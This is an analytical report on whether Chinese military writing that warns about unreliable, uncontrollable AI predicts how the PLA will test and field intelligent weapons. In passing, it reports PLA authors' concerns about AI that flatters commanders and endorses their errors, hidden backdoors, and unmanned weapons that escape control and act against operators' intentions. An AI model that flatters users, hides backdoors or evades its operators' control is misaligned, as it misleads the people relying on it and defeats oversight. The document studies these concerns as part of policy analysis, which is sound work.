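# Do Chinese military warnings about AI predict how China will field intelligent weapons?

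## What counts as a warning and what counts as a fielding standard

Chinese officers, military academics and weapons engineers often warn in print that AI-guided weapons are unreliable, that nobody can fully explain how they produce their outputs, and that people may lose control of them. Should we therefore expect China to test such weapons for longer before fielding them, and to delegate fewer decisions to them? This question is imprecise about both the warnings and the fielding standard. A warning can come from a senior commander or from an engineer seeking funding for a laboratory, and a military can test more while also delegating more.

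The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces, including the navy and air force, and answers to the Communist Party. A reorganization that began in 2016 replaced its seven military regions with five joint theater commands. *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine* (Finkelstein, 2021) describes this change as part of an attempt to get the services to fight together. The PLA has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data of its own for training AI weapons, and outsiders have no recent wartime record of how it treats weapons it doubts.

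The Central Military Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs, commands the PLA. Bickers writes in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* that even day-to-day defense matters go up to Xi. The commission has had seven seats since 2017, but purges have emptied most of them. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted two remaining members in August 2026: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Wu (2026), in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*, reported the same two on October 29. These two men could turn a warning into an order for the whole force, but the people who write the warnings are several layers below them.

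Intelligentization is the PLA's term for modernizing its forces with AI and related technologies. In Chinese doctrine, it is the last of three overlapping phases, after mechanization (engines and armor) and informatization (networks and precision strike). In a 2017 speech, Xi told the PLA to speed it up, and Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, call it one of his top priorities. It is hard to say exactly what intelligentization requires. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, points out that the PLA has released no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war and deliberately keeps its definitions vague.

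In this report, intelligent weapons are weapons that use AI to find, track, select or strike targets, whether or not a person approves each strike. Chinese definitions vary in breadth. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, quotes the PLA's 2011 dictionary, which limits the term "AI weapon" to weapons that pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. A working group at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) defined the term more broadly in a glossary of AI terms, *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024). Its definition requires only "a certain degree" of autonomous decision-making, recognition, tracking and attack, and it includes supporting equipment. An author who warns about "intelligent weapons" may therefore mean a self-directing missile or a system with much less autonomy.

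### Who writes, and where

Bresnick collected 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to military AI, and sorted them by the authors' employers. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20, defense industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 listed no author affiliation.

Three PLA institutions matter most. The Academy of Military Science is the PLA's central institute for strategy and doctrine. The National Defense University educates senior officers and publishes its own textbooks. The National University of Defense Technology specializes in technical work and is the most common affiliation in Bresnick's set. It also houses a laboratory for precision guidance and automatic target recognition, so some of its staff study the dangers of AI weapons while others build parts for them. State defense companies,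 such as the electronics group CETC and the missile maker CASIC, also do both.

Authors at civilian universities have less of that conflict, but they probably know less. As Bresnick says, they have limited access to sensitive military work, and the PLA authors who do have access may not be allowed to write about it.

How much weight a text deserves depends on where it appeared. The regulations and guidelines issued by the Central Military Commission deserve the most. (The PLA has no single word for what Western militaries call doctrine; Finkelstein lists "operations regulations" and "operational methods" among the terms it uses instead.) These documents bind the force, but outsiders almost never get to read them. When the commission issued new guidelines on joint operations in November 2020, Finkelstein found about three dozen Chinese articles announcing them, most in nearly identical official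 language, but no published text of the guidelines. Observers can therefore learn that a rule exists and roughly what it concerns, but not how strict it is.

The textbooks rank below the regulations. The most important is *The Science of Military Strategy*, which the PLA teaches to its officers. In *Observations on PLA Studies*, Mattis (2015) relays a test for whether such books are authoritative. Those that are tend to have an editorial committee instead of a named author, and several PLA departments will have agreed the text. A warning in such a book would be good evidence of what the PLA teaches. But the books are old, and the standard text on campaigns, which dates from 2006, does not address AI. In *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, Morris (2026) would like the PLA to publish more of these books, but still calls them "guideposts, not predictors, of behavior".

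PLA Daily is the Central Military Commission's official newspaper, and many of the warnings that reach foreign readers first appear there. Serving personnel and military civilians staff it, and the commission's Political Work Department supervises it, according to State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026). Nothing runs in it without institutional authorization. Lim rightly concludes from this that the newspaper shows which positions the institution has repeatedly authorized and declined to revise, but cannot show what officers privately believe.

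PLA Daily publishes thousands of articles a year, and they don't all agree. On New Year's Eve 2024 it ran an article arguing that AI must remain a tool under human judgment, which The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reported abroad. In April 2026 it ran a commentary urging the PLA to integrate AI faster (Liu 2026). Articles in the same newspaper also differ in authority. 88 Bar's *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports* describes a scheme by Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, that sorts Chinese statements into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative. Commentaries signed by individual scholars represent an outlet's views less directly than those its own staff write under a collective pen name. Miller devised the scheme for diplomacy, but it seems reasonable to treat an officer's signed essay on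 AI like a scholar's signed commentary.

Journal articles carry the least authority but the most detail, including engineers' explanations of which sensors fail and why a test range is unlike a battlefield. Mattis cautions that most published opinions on tactics are "just opinions, not statements of PLA intentions", and that PLA authors often blur what the force has with what it would like to have. The PLA seems dissatisfied with this literature too. New regulations on military theory work took effect on March 1, 2026, and Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, quotes complaints in PLA Daily about "self-directed agendas" and exaggerated results. The regulations are meant to tie research to needs that units report up the chain. If that works, a journal warning from 2027 will be better evidence of what the institution wants studied than one from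 2021.

White papers and Foreign Ministry statements are hard to place on this ladder because they are official but also written with foreign readers in mind. Chang said of one defense white paper that it did not formally direct military policy and was mainly useful as a guide to the public image the government wants for the PLA.

So outsiders can read only the texts that are not binding. Their access to information is also shrinking. In February 2025 China's internet regulator restricted the online publication of military information. According to Morris, the banned subjects include the development and testing of weapons systems, which is the information outsiders would most want.

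### Four parts of a fielding standard

Fielding means issuing a system to operational units for use, as opposed to developing it or trying it out. A fielding standard is what the system must show in tests, and what human control it must keep, before that happens. It helps to split the standard into four parts, because a military can be strict on one and lax on the next:

- the written rule, which says what must happen before and during use;
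- the test threshold, meaning the score a system has to reach and the conditions in which it has to reach it;
- the degree of autonomy that commanders permit in use;
- actual practice, or what units do on a bad day with an inspection coming.

In an invented case, a coastal brigade receives forty small drones that fly as a swarm, search the shore for enemy radar trucks and dive on them. The written rule is strict: a human commander must approve every attack. The test threshold is weaker than it looks, because the swarm had to recognize 95 out of 100 trucks only in clear weather, with the trucks parked and nobody jamming the radio link. The permitted autonomy is broad, because the brigade counts one approval as covering an "attack" on a ten-kilometer box for thirty minutes, and the drones choose which trucks to hit inside it. Practice is looser still, because inspectors grade the brigade on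 speed and the duty officer has learned to approve each box within a few seconds.

Someone who saw only the written rule would call this force cautious. Another force with the same swarm but no written rule would look reckless from outside, even if its engineers refused to release the drones until they could cope with fog, decoys and jamming, and its officers chose every truck by hand because they didn't trust the software.

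Outsiders mostly see written rules, if any exist. In 2020 Kania knew of no Chinese counterpart to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and no public statement of how the PLA conducts tests. The hypothetical swarm is a reason not to infer too much from that absence, or from a rule that appears later.

### Three worries that get lumped together

"Unreliable AI" in news coverage can refer to any of three complaints, and they bear on different parts of the standard.

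One worry is that the weapon does not work, for example because it mistakes a bus for a truck or an enemy fools it with doctored images. The CISS working group defines reliability as the ability to keep producing the intended results under varied conditions, with some resistance to attack and a fallback for serious failures. This worry is mainly relevant to the test threshold.

Another defect is that nobody can stop the weapon. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found PLA Daily authors writing about unmanned weapons that escape control and act against their operators' intentions. Whether a weapon can be stopped doesn't depend on how accurate it is, so better target recognition doesn't fix this defect. The remedies are a reliable way to recall the weapon and limits on where and how long it may act alone.

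The remaining worry is that the machine takes the commander's decision. The PLA has a principle here, the commander's final authority: a human commander makes the decision and answers for it. No weapon need be involved. A decision support system, which is software that sorts information and proposes options, can crowd out a commander's judgment while working exactly as its designers intended. (There are mixed cases. The South China Morning Post reported a PLA Daily article about AI that flatters its users and endorses their errors. There the commander still decides, but on bad advice, which is closer to a reliability problem.)

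Chinese texts do not always distinguish these either. The CISS glossary's entry for controllability covers both the power to halt a system and the rule that humans bear final responsibility, although the glossary has separate entries for ending a task and for confirming a decision. The entry for confirming a decision describes people reviewing a decision after the AI has made it, which the brigade's duty officer could claim to be doing by tapping "approve" every few seconds.

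The distinction matters most because different worries can lead to opposite choices about how much to delegate to machines. Suppose PLA engineers warn that a drone swarm fails when an enemy jams its radio link. They could ask for a better link, or for drones that choose targets themselves and so need no link. Some writers in Bresnick's survey do argue for more autonomy as a way around poor communications. In that second case, acting on a sincere warning about reliability would mean delegating more.

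### Three readings of the warnings

Analysts have read the warnings in three ways:

- Restraint: the authors mean what they write, and the PLA will test harder and delegate less as a result.
- A message abroad: the warnings exist largely for foreign readers, to make China look responsible or to encourage its rivals to slow down.
- A bid for resources: research institutes describe problems that they would like the money, and the authority, to solve.

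These explanations can all be true of the same article. An engineer may believe a swarm is unsafe and also want a new test range for it, and an editor may publish the article partly because it will make a good impression on diplomats in Geneva. Evidence that the engineer wanted the test range would not show that the swarm was safe, or that the PLA would wait for the range before fielding the swarm.

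## What Chinese military authors say about unreliable AI

All three readings depend on the claim that Chinese military authors often warn about AI. They do in technical journals, and some of their complaints are very specific. But most of those who complain also want the PLA to have more AI soon. Counts of these warnings can also overstate how common they are, if researchers searched specifically for articles about obstacles.

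### What the journal authors complain about

Bresnick searched the titles and abstracts of articles from 2020 to 2022 in CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic journals, for AI or machine learning paired with words for weapons, deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability. He discarded the irrelevant results and read the remaining 130 articles in full. The 59 articles on obstacles came from these 130, and he logged the concerns and recommendations in each.

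That is 45 percent, but it wouldn't be the right figure for Chinese military writing as a whole.

 Six of his seven search pairs concerned deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, which are subjects that attract worriers. (The seventh, "weapon" plus "artificial intelligence", may still have brought in most of the articles.)

Many of the complaints are about explainability. When a neural network labels a radar return as a warship, an officer can't check the reasons. Some authors call this problem a main bottleneck for the whole technology, and others expect commanders to distrust recommendations that nobody can explain. One warning concerns nuclear command and early warning, where a poorly explained output could do the most damage.

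Chinese military authors also doubt that AI systems are robust, meaning that they keep working when conditions change or an enemy interferes. Networks trained on narrow data generalize badly, and an opponent can fool them with inputs designed to cause errors. Some authors want restrictions on military AI because people may not be able to control it fully. Shortages of training data and the risk of escalation are also common concerns.

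Several authors describe AI as "weak", fit only for narrow tasks with clear boundaries. Few people would write that now, but the newest articles in the set date from December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT. The complaints about unexplained outputs and doctored inputs have held up much better.

Chinese military authors say that the PLA has too few standards for data, deep learning and intelligent weapons generally. Some note that developers are building unmanned boats and submarines without robust standards. Testing is also difficult because nobody can try an autonomous weapon in every situation a war might produce, trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and it is hard to measure how "intelligent" a system is. The proposed remedies include standard datasets for evaluating AI-enabled missiles, dedicated sites for testing unmanned equipment, and trials of each component before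 anyone links them. A drone, for example, would have to pass tests alone and then again as part of a swarm.

Almost none of these warnings are calls to wait. Bresnick reports that "at least one expert" explicitly urged caution in applying military AI, but the usual recommendation is more research, and the authors he surveyed generally favor building the weapons despite the risks they describe.

He does not claim that the authors he surveyed influence the PLA, and he warns that self-censorship may have changed what they wrote and that state censorship may have removed whole publications. His most debatable choice is to treat recommendations as evidence of weaknesses, on the grounds that criticizing the PLA openly can damage a career. This is sensible, but a recommendation does not necessarily indicate a weakness, since even engineers whose missiles work would like better test data. The problem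 is worst for testing, where the articles go into more detail about how to build a good system than about what is wrong with the present one.

Earlier surveys were about the same size as Bresnick's, which used 59 articles. Ryan Fedasiuk used 58, and CNA, a US research organization, used 52. Together, the three surveys cover at most 169 articles, a small share of a literature that runs to thousands.

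### How the worries changed after ChatGPT

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025, including work from 16 journals in which PLA researchers publish. By then, Chinese military authors were worrying about hallucination (an AI system presenting false statements as true), hidden backdoors, and mistakes so unlike human ones that staff would not think to look for them. They also wrote about "information cocoons", in which software keeps giving a commander the same kind of evidence until he stops looking for any other.

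Several of these worries are about the user as much as the machine. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that because a model cannot take responsibility, its users have to understand its limits, ask it suitable questions and decide in advance who is accountable. Other authors proposed standard training courses and a library of example cases. An army that took this advice would train its officers better, but it might not spend more time testing its software.

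Wang and colleagues found surprisingly little about escalation or about AI acting outside human control, whereas most of the authors Bresnick cites had worried about strategic stability. The surveys probably differ because they covered different material, not because PLA researchers stopped worrying in between. Bresnick searched for "strategic stability" by name, while the newer survey drew on journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, where an engineer correcting for radar interference has no particular reason to discuss escalation. Wang and colleagues add that the PLA may keep such discussion in classified journals, leave it to civilians, or not be interested. They also had to rely on abstracts or summaries for some articles, and authors tend to put their reservations later in the text.

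They say, though, that the "vast majority" of the AI research they reviewed is about strengthening weapons, getting weapons to work together, and shortening the time between finding a target and striking it.

### What the counts in PLA Daily show

Lim covers far more text but examines it much less closely. Lim started with more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026, of which about 57,000 deal with AI, command or Party control. Lim then searched their full text for set phrases, such as "the commander decides" or "humans bear final responsibility".

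| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Articles asserting the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |

Lim concludes that the more PLA Daily writes about intelligent warfare, the more often it insists that a human must have final authority. That is correct, but the rise looks smaller when compared with the number of articles about AI and command, which roughly tripled over the same years. Those articles are a better baseline because an article about robots in a supply depot has no reason to mention the commander's final authority. If six more articles in 2018 had contained one of the phrases, the assertions would have exactly tripled too. The safest conclusion is that PLA Daily has kept repeating the principle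 at about the same rate while AI has become more important. This is some evidence that the newspaper is not preparing its readers for machines that decide alone, because it would probably have begun to drop the phrase if it were.

Keyword counts count an article that argues for human control throughout the same as one that adds a line about it in the last paragraph, and they leave out articles that make the point in other words. They also cannot show what an author means by a decision, which could mean approving each target or approving every target in a ten-kilometer box. Lim acknowledges the general problem and says that the numbers show how often the paper uses a framing, not what each article means.

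A bigger problem with predicting fielding standards from these numbers is that PLA Daily usually justifies the commander's final authority on the grounds that only a human can bear responsibility for war. That reason would apply equally to a machine that never made a mistake, so someone could accept it without having a view on how long to test a drone. The newspaper was still giving this reason on December 3, 2026, when *How Command Literacy Can Meet the Challenge of Algorithms* described human intelligence as irreplaceable in decisions about war.

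Takagi examined the arguments in a smaller set of PLA Daily articles. Of about 370 articles on military theory in 2023, 132 dealt with military AI. He found 40 on decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on influencing what people think and 10 on keeping track of the battlefield. Besides runaway weapons, the authors worried about biased training data, unintended first strikes and chatbots that give random answers to military questions outside their training data.

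Takagi reports two arguments these writers gave for going ahead despite the problems. The first is that a large enough model with enough data may develop abilities that today's systems show no sign of. The second is an analogy with London in the early twentieth century, when 300,000 horses covered the streets in manure. The problem seemed insoluble until cars replaced the horses. In the same way, they argued, AI may change war so much that many of today's difficulties stop mattering.

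An officer who finds the analogy convincing can agree with every published warning and still see little reason to hold back until engineers solve the problems one by one. The analogy also ignores the problems that cars caused. Some of the 2023 authors went further, expecting AI to run the whole process from planning to combat and to surpass most commanders, though they published this in the same newspaper that regularly tells commanders they are irreplaceable.

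### Warnings and enthusiasm in 2026

The most specific recent warning is a June 2026 PLA Daily article about AI that flatters its users. Liu, in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, quotes it as calling the tendency a "severe threat". Models flatter because developers train them partly on human feedback, and people tend to reward agreement. For example, if a staff officer has already decided that the enemy will land in the north, a model asked for an assessment might play down the evidence for the south. According to the article, such flattery makes miscalculation, losses and collateral damage more likely.

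This is a good warning because it identifies a cause and how the harm could happen, and an engineer could design a test for it. But it concerns software that advises commanders, so it is weak evidence of how the PLA would test a missile that finds its own target.

A longer article from August shows how caution and enthusiasm usually fit together. *Grasping the Laws of Building Military Agents* (Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao, 2026) defines "military agents" as the hardware, algorithms and rules that let machines identify targets, assess a situation and plan actions by themselves. The first three of its four main sections explain what these agents are, what technology they need and how to use them. The last covers risk, starting with loss of control. It warns that more autonomous agents are less predictable, and that one bad judgment could set off a catastrophic chain of events. It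 also discusses unclear responsibility for killing, and soldiers who lose their skills because they depend on machines.

They advise against ignoring these risks, but consider it even worse to abandon the technology because of them. They ask for safety measures throughout development, several emergency cutoffs, ethical rules and better training for people. They do not mention a test that an agent must pass before units receive it. This omission is more serious because they also treat continued learning in combat as one of an agent's defining features, and a weapon that changes its own algorithms during a war will differ from the version that was tested.

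Other articles contain hardly any caution. In *Striving to Be First on the Intelligentization Track* (PLA Daily, November 25), Zhang Xicheng (2026) compares preparing for intelligentized war to an exam question that is compulsory and also goes to whoever answers first. He calls failing to answer "the greatest risk" and says the PLA has no choice but to race. But he also wants more realistic trials. He argues that equipment kept in laboratories and on display stands will not produce fighting power, so units should work with it in hard, contested exercises.

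The exercises Zhang has in mind are meant to turn technology into combat capability, and he complains about units that already have new equipment but command it in old ways. Such exercises may well reveal faults, but they would not keep a faulty system out of the brigade, because the brigade would already have it. They are therefore weak evidence that Zhang supports stricter testing before systems are fielded.

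PLA Daily has also published a different kind of skepticism, more about armies than about AI. *Military Rules Before Algorithms*, from October 1, opened by arguing that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war through technology alone, and that a technical lead does not turn into combat capability by itself. Three weeks later, the essay *Grasping the Situation and Trend of Military Intelligentization* opened with Engels's remark that usable military technology forces changes in how armies fight, often against the commander's will.

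These are signed or individual articles in one newspaper, so none carries much more authority than the others. An analyst could make the PLA look worried by quoting only the June warning, or reckless by quoting only Zhang. None of the surveys gives a ratio of cautious to enthusiastic articles, and one would be hard to produce because so many authors are both.

### Criticizing the PLA by way of foreigners

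PLA authors have good reasons not to write that a Chinese weapon does not work. Mark Metcalf, who has studied Chinese writing on the ethics of military AI, describes how they instead summarize foreign scholars' criticisms of AI weapons and leave readers to apply them to the PLA.

Bresnick cites PLA-affiliated authors who discuss a 2011 cyberattack on American drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada and note that even the most advanced militaries remain vulnerable. A Chinese reader can easily infer that a less advanced military is vulnerable too. Other authors he cites describe how the US military delayed expanding its unmanned forces because its systems could not work together, and then argue for common Chinese standards.

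Passages that could be read as coded criticism of the PLA can also be plain criticism of the United States. Wang and colleagues quote researchers at the National University of Defense Technology who warn, "taking an individual hegemonic country as an example", that autonomous weapons make military intervention easier. That could be a veiled comment on all such weapons, including China's, but it reads more naturally as a complaint about the United States. An analyst who treats every criticism of America as coded criticism of the PLA will find dissent whether or not it exists, because no text could disprove that reading.

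It seems better to check whether a paper that describes an American failure also recommends a fix for China. If it does, as in the paper on common standards, the author probably thinks China has the problem too. Otherwise, we can say only that the author knows about the American failure.

### How much of the caution is borrowed

If PLA authors take so much from foreign writing, they may have borrowed some of their worries too. Takagi found that the dangers PLA Daily authors listed were like those in American articles, and Bresnick found that the doubts of the authors he studied largely matched the Pentagon's. Many of these authors follow the US military closely, and several describe its publicly reported AI tests. The vocabulary of humans "in", "on" and "out of" the loop is also familiar from English-language debates.

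Part of the resemblance between Chinese and Western complaints may come from how the surveys are organized. Bresnick sorted the Chinese complaints under explainability, robustness, bias and similar headings, which will make them look like Western ones. The technology must also account for part of the resemblance. Chinese and American neural networks fail in similar ways, so competent engineers in both countries should list similar problems.

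Warnings borrowed from American research can still be true and sincere, but they tell us less about the PLA. If twenty Chinese articles repeat one American report, they amount to roughly one observation, and that observation is not about a Chinese weapon. The warning may still apply to Chinese systems. An engineer who learns from an American paper that small changes to an image can fool a classifier has learned something true about Chinese classifiers too.

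An analyst could start with warnings that contain local detail, since these are the most likely to reflect something the authors have seen. In Bresnick's set, authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complain that some Chinese military data exists only on paper and that hardly anyone digitizes it. They would not need to copy that complaint from the Pentagon. The same goes for complaints about the quality of Chinese-made sensors, or about exercises that are too small and too gentle to resemble combat.

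Researchers could also sort the articles by whether their footnotes trace the warning to a Chinese trial, a foreign report or nothing. Dates would also help, because a worry that appears in Chinese journals soon after a prominent American publication is more likely to be borrowed from abroad than one that follows a Chinese exercise.

Omissions are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors largely pass over several dangers that Western authors routinely discuss, including the spread of weapons of mass destruction. This is evidence against wholesale copying, which would have included those dangers, but PLA authors could still have copied the engineering problems and left out the political ones.

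Cautious language about AI can also come from China's own leadership. *Mastering the Swift Horse of AI*, a July 2026 PLA Daily article by Wen Lihao and Yang Aihua, discusses a speech in which Xi said that China would keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", like a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. The article is about AI in general and does not discuss weapons. But it shows that an officer can call for reliable, controllable AI without having read American research or seen a Chinese system fail, because the phrase comes from Xi, who chairs the Central Military Commission.

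## The view that the warnings reflect real restraint

Some analysts take the warnings at close to face value. In their view, PLA engineers and officers call AI weapons unreliable because they believe it, and the PLA is likely to hold such weapons back for that reason. The full argument is scattered over several studies, but it goes roughly like this:

- The authors write in Chinese for other Chinese specialists, so they have little to gain by pretending.
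- They have been making similar complaints since at least 2018.
- The harms they describe would fall on the PLA itself.
- The Communist Party does not want decisions about force to escape its command.
- What these specialists believe makes its way into requirements, tests and rules for using weapons.

That last step has the least evidence, but without it the argument would show only what some engineers think.

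### Why the authors would mean it

Bresnick argues that the authors he studied are unlikely to misdescribe the technology on purpose, because they write for Chinese defense experts. More than three-quarters of the 59 articles he reviewed appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defense industry or other government bodies. An engineer who exaggerated the faults of neural networks there would mislead colleagues who build missiles. Foreigners can read these journals too, but an author who wanted to impress them would probably choose a better-known publication than *Aerodynamic Missile Journal*.

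The complaints are also fairly consistent over time. Lim cites a 2018 PLA Daily article calling humans the "leading factor" in war. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, describes a 2019 paper in which specialists at the Academy of Military Science asked who would be accountable if an intelligent weapon destroyed a civilian target by mistake. He also describes a 2020 PLA Daily article warning that design flaws and operating errors could make smart weapons "short-circuit". Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, drew on Chinese articles from December 2024 and February 2025 and found that trust in AI was still low, at least for nuclear command. This consistency counts against the idea that the warnings served a single, passing diplomatic need. It does not prove that they are sincere, since a slogan can also be repeated for years.

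The military reasons for restraint are the strongest part of the case because they don't depend on goodwill. The Chinese military writers Bresnick cites worry that AI systems will attack friendly forces, start or escalate wars, and lose the trust of the soldiers who operate them. Even a general who cared nothing for the law of war would not want a drone swarm to attack his own radar trucks. Soldiers who distrust a system may use it badly or not at all, which would limit its use even without a rule from Beijing.

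The same literature also contains warnings about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Soldiers won't use a swarm they trust too little, but they will approve whatever it proposes if they trust it too much. We can't tell from the journal articles which problem is more common in PLA units.

### Party control as a reason for human control

Kania points out that Chinese leaders have long prized centralized control of the military, so they may be reluctant to give up control to individual people, "let alone machines", for fear of losing the Party's "absolute command". Metcalf goes further, saying that current PLA doctrine does not accept an operator handing control of a lethal weapon to AI. He says the PLA is trying to reconcile incompatible goals, because it wants the benefits of autonomy while the Party wants absolute control. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson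 (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, mapped the domestic debate across official, military and academic sources and list "the primacy of Party-led human control" among the debate's three defining principles.

This motive is believable, but analysts have mostly inferred it. Metcalf found that none of the texts he read on military AI ethics discussed the Party, perhaps because they assumed its role. In the PLA Daily articles Lim studied, operational language about commanders and battlefields is well over 20 times as common as language about Party control. Lim warns against making too much of that ratio, since professional duty and Party control are not separate in the PLA, and an officer who defends the commander's authority may also be defending his profession against political interference. Still, the articles are poor evidence that the Party's fear of losing control explains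 the caution.

Distrust of delegation does not always favor restraint. If leaders distrust delegation to people as well as to machines, they may prefer a missile that does exactly what headquarters programmed over a brigade commander who uses his own judgment.

### How far the analysts go

Nobody in this group predicts lasting restraint, though Kania comes closest on human control. In 2020 she expected that, in the near term, the PLA would keep people "in the loop", where a person must approve an attack, or at least "on the loop", where a person supervises and can step in. She found no clear evidence that the PLA was more eager than other militaries to remove people from the loop. She called it relatively pragmatic about safety but warned that it could rush out unsafe or untested weapons, partly because it had so little recent experience of how things go wrong in battle.

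Bresnick concludes more narrowly that at least some Chinese strategists may have misgivings about using unproven AI in war, contrary to some American accounts of Chinese thinking. He doesn't use this to predict how China will field intelligent weapons.

Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) argue in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* that China's ambivalence comes from competing ideas of human control, which are produced by practices in the economy, science, defense and diplomacy. If so, it may be a mistake to ask whether "China" is sincere. An engineer could sincerely want a weapon that people can recall while an exporter wants one that sells. Restraint would then have real supporters who might not get their way.

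### From a journal article to a fielding rule

Suppose an engineer publishes a trial in which a drone swarm could no longer tell radar trucks from buses when its radio link was jammed. For this to change what the PLA fields, an official would have to turn the problem into a requirement, such as 95 percent recognition under jamming. Testers would have to fail swarms that fell short, and senior officers would have to accept the delay. Changing how units use the swarm would instead take a rule of engagement (an order about when and at what troops may fire) that forbade, for example, letting the swarm attack across a wide area while the link was down.

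The beginning of this path is partly documented. Bresnick notes that recent reforms directed the Academy of Military Science to combine new technologies with new ways of fighting. Some of the academy's AI specialists wrote the 2019 paper on risks, and according to Kania, the academy held a conference in September 2019 on the legal issues that military AI raises. Metcalf cites a PLA-funded 2021 study of the ethics of autonomous weapons by scientists at the National University of Defense Technology. So the PLA funds some of the warnings, and people close to the writing of doctrine hear them.

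None of these studies traces a warning into a requirement, a test threshold or a rule of engagement, so the view assumes that the warnings affect how weapons are built and used. Gerald Mako, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), says that China's legal reviews of new weapons remain opaque and that the defense industry often puts speed ahead of safeguards. His evidence for the second claim is largely that he found little public documentation of safeguards, but he would also have found little if the PLA had strict safeguards and kept them secret.

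An obvious objection is that the people who wrote the warnings have no influence on weapons programs. Bresnick does not claim they do, and in an article for Lawfare he saw no indication that Beijing would soon change its official guidance on managing military crises, despite scholars' growing concern that AI could speed up escalation. This is only weak evidence against the restraint view, because guidance on crises differs from a test for drones.

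A defender of this view could reply that a warning can predict a rule without influencing it, provided that the warning's author and the person who writes the rule have both seen the same weapon fail. The journals would then serve as a sample of what PLA engineers know. This is a good reply, but it only covers warnings that come from Chinese trials. The university's 2021 study isn't one of these, since every work it cited was published outside China.

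### Headquarters software, missiles and swarms

Even if the PLA is sincere about the commander's final authority, the principle might do little to limit its weapons. It applies most naturally to headquarters software that proposes a plan for an officer to accept or reject. But a missile seeker, which finds and homes in on the target, works after the officer has decided.

Kania quotes a senior designer at the missile maker CASIC who expected future cruise missiles to have a "fire-and-forget mode", in which nobody needs to guide them after launch. The commander who orders the launch has made a decision and can answer for it, so the principle is already satisfied before the missile's seeker selects one of two ships as its target.

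Swarms are harder to reconcile with close human control. In March 2026 the electronics group CETC demonstrated its Atlas system. Mako reports that one operator directed up to 96 drones, and CETC claimed that the drones could distinguish targets and divide up tasks by themselves. Approving one target for each of 96 drones, at ten seconds per target, would take the operator 16 minutes. The demonstration does not show what units are allowed to do with Atlas, but the design makes much more sense if one approval covers many drones.

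The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* points out that a weapon with substantial autonomy could still meet the standard of "appropriate" human involvement in China's diplomatic language.

The evidence of caution is also strongest for nuclear weapons. The low trust that Yuan describes concerns nuclear command, and Kania thought it "all but certain" that Xi would remain in the loop for nuclear decisions. According to The Washington Times (2025), Larry Wortzel contrasts Xi's agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of nuclear control with the push for AI-enabled "kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) in PLA writings at lower levels. Xi's handling of nuclear missiles is therefore weak evidence of how the PLA will use AI in conventional weapons such as a coastal brigade's drones.

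Supporters of the restraint view can answer that some of the warnings are about weapons in the field. In a 2021 PLA Daily debate that Metcalf describes, one writer predicted that unmanned systems would do nearly all the fighting. The other replied that humans must control the "right to fire". The newspaper left the question open, so the debate isn't evidence of a settled rule, but one writer did argue for human control over weapons as well as planning.

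The Party also has a reason to care about particular weapons, because a drone that fires on an American ship in peacetime could start a war that Xi did not choose. Once a war has begun, one more mistaken strike matters less to him, and jamming makes it harder to keep a person involved. China would therefore probably control armed drones on patrol near Taiwan more tightly than the same drones during an invasion.

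### Caution that may not last

Many of the warnings are about what AI cannot do yet. Bresnick says most of the experts who discuss AI's shortcomings question whether anyone can use it responsibly and effectively "at least in its current state". The 2021 university study called a combination of humans and machines the "current optimal weapon system". A Chinese article summarized in *The China AI and Autonomy Report* treats having a human in the loop as an intermediate stage for autonomous weapons. These authors could drop their objections as the technology improves without changing their underlying views.

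This damages the restraint view less than it may seem to. "Don't field it until it works" is a good standard for fielding weapons. Suppose a force has always required a swarm to recognize 95 percent of trucks under jamming. If the swarm recognizes 70 percent in 2022 and 96 percent in 2027, the force will hold it back and then release it. The warnings would stop even though the force had not relaxed its standard, so their disappearance would not show that they had been insincere.

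The warnings can predict lasting restraint only if they rest on reasons that better performance would not remove. One such reason is the claim that only a human can bear responsibility for war, but the PLA could easily satisfy it by naming a responsible officer for each swarm. The Party's concern for control looks more durable, but it is partly a technical problem. If engineers could give headquarters a dependable way to monitor and recall a weapon, the Party might have few objections left. Metcalf expects the PLA to avoid fully autonomous systems in the near term, but he would be surprised if it did not adopt them once it had solved the control problem to its own satisfaction.

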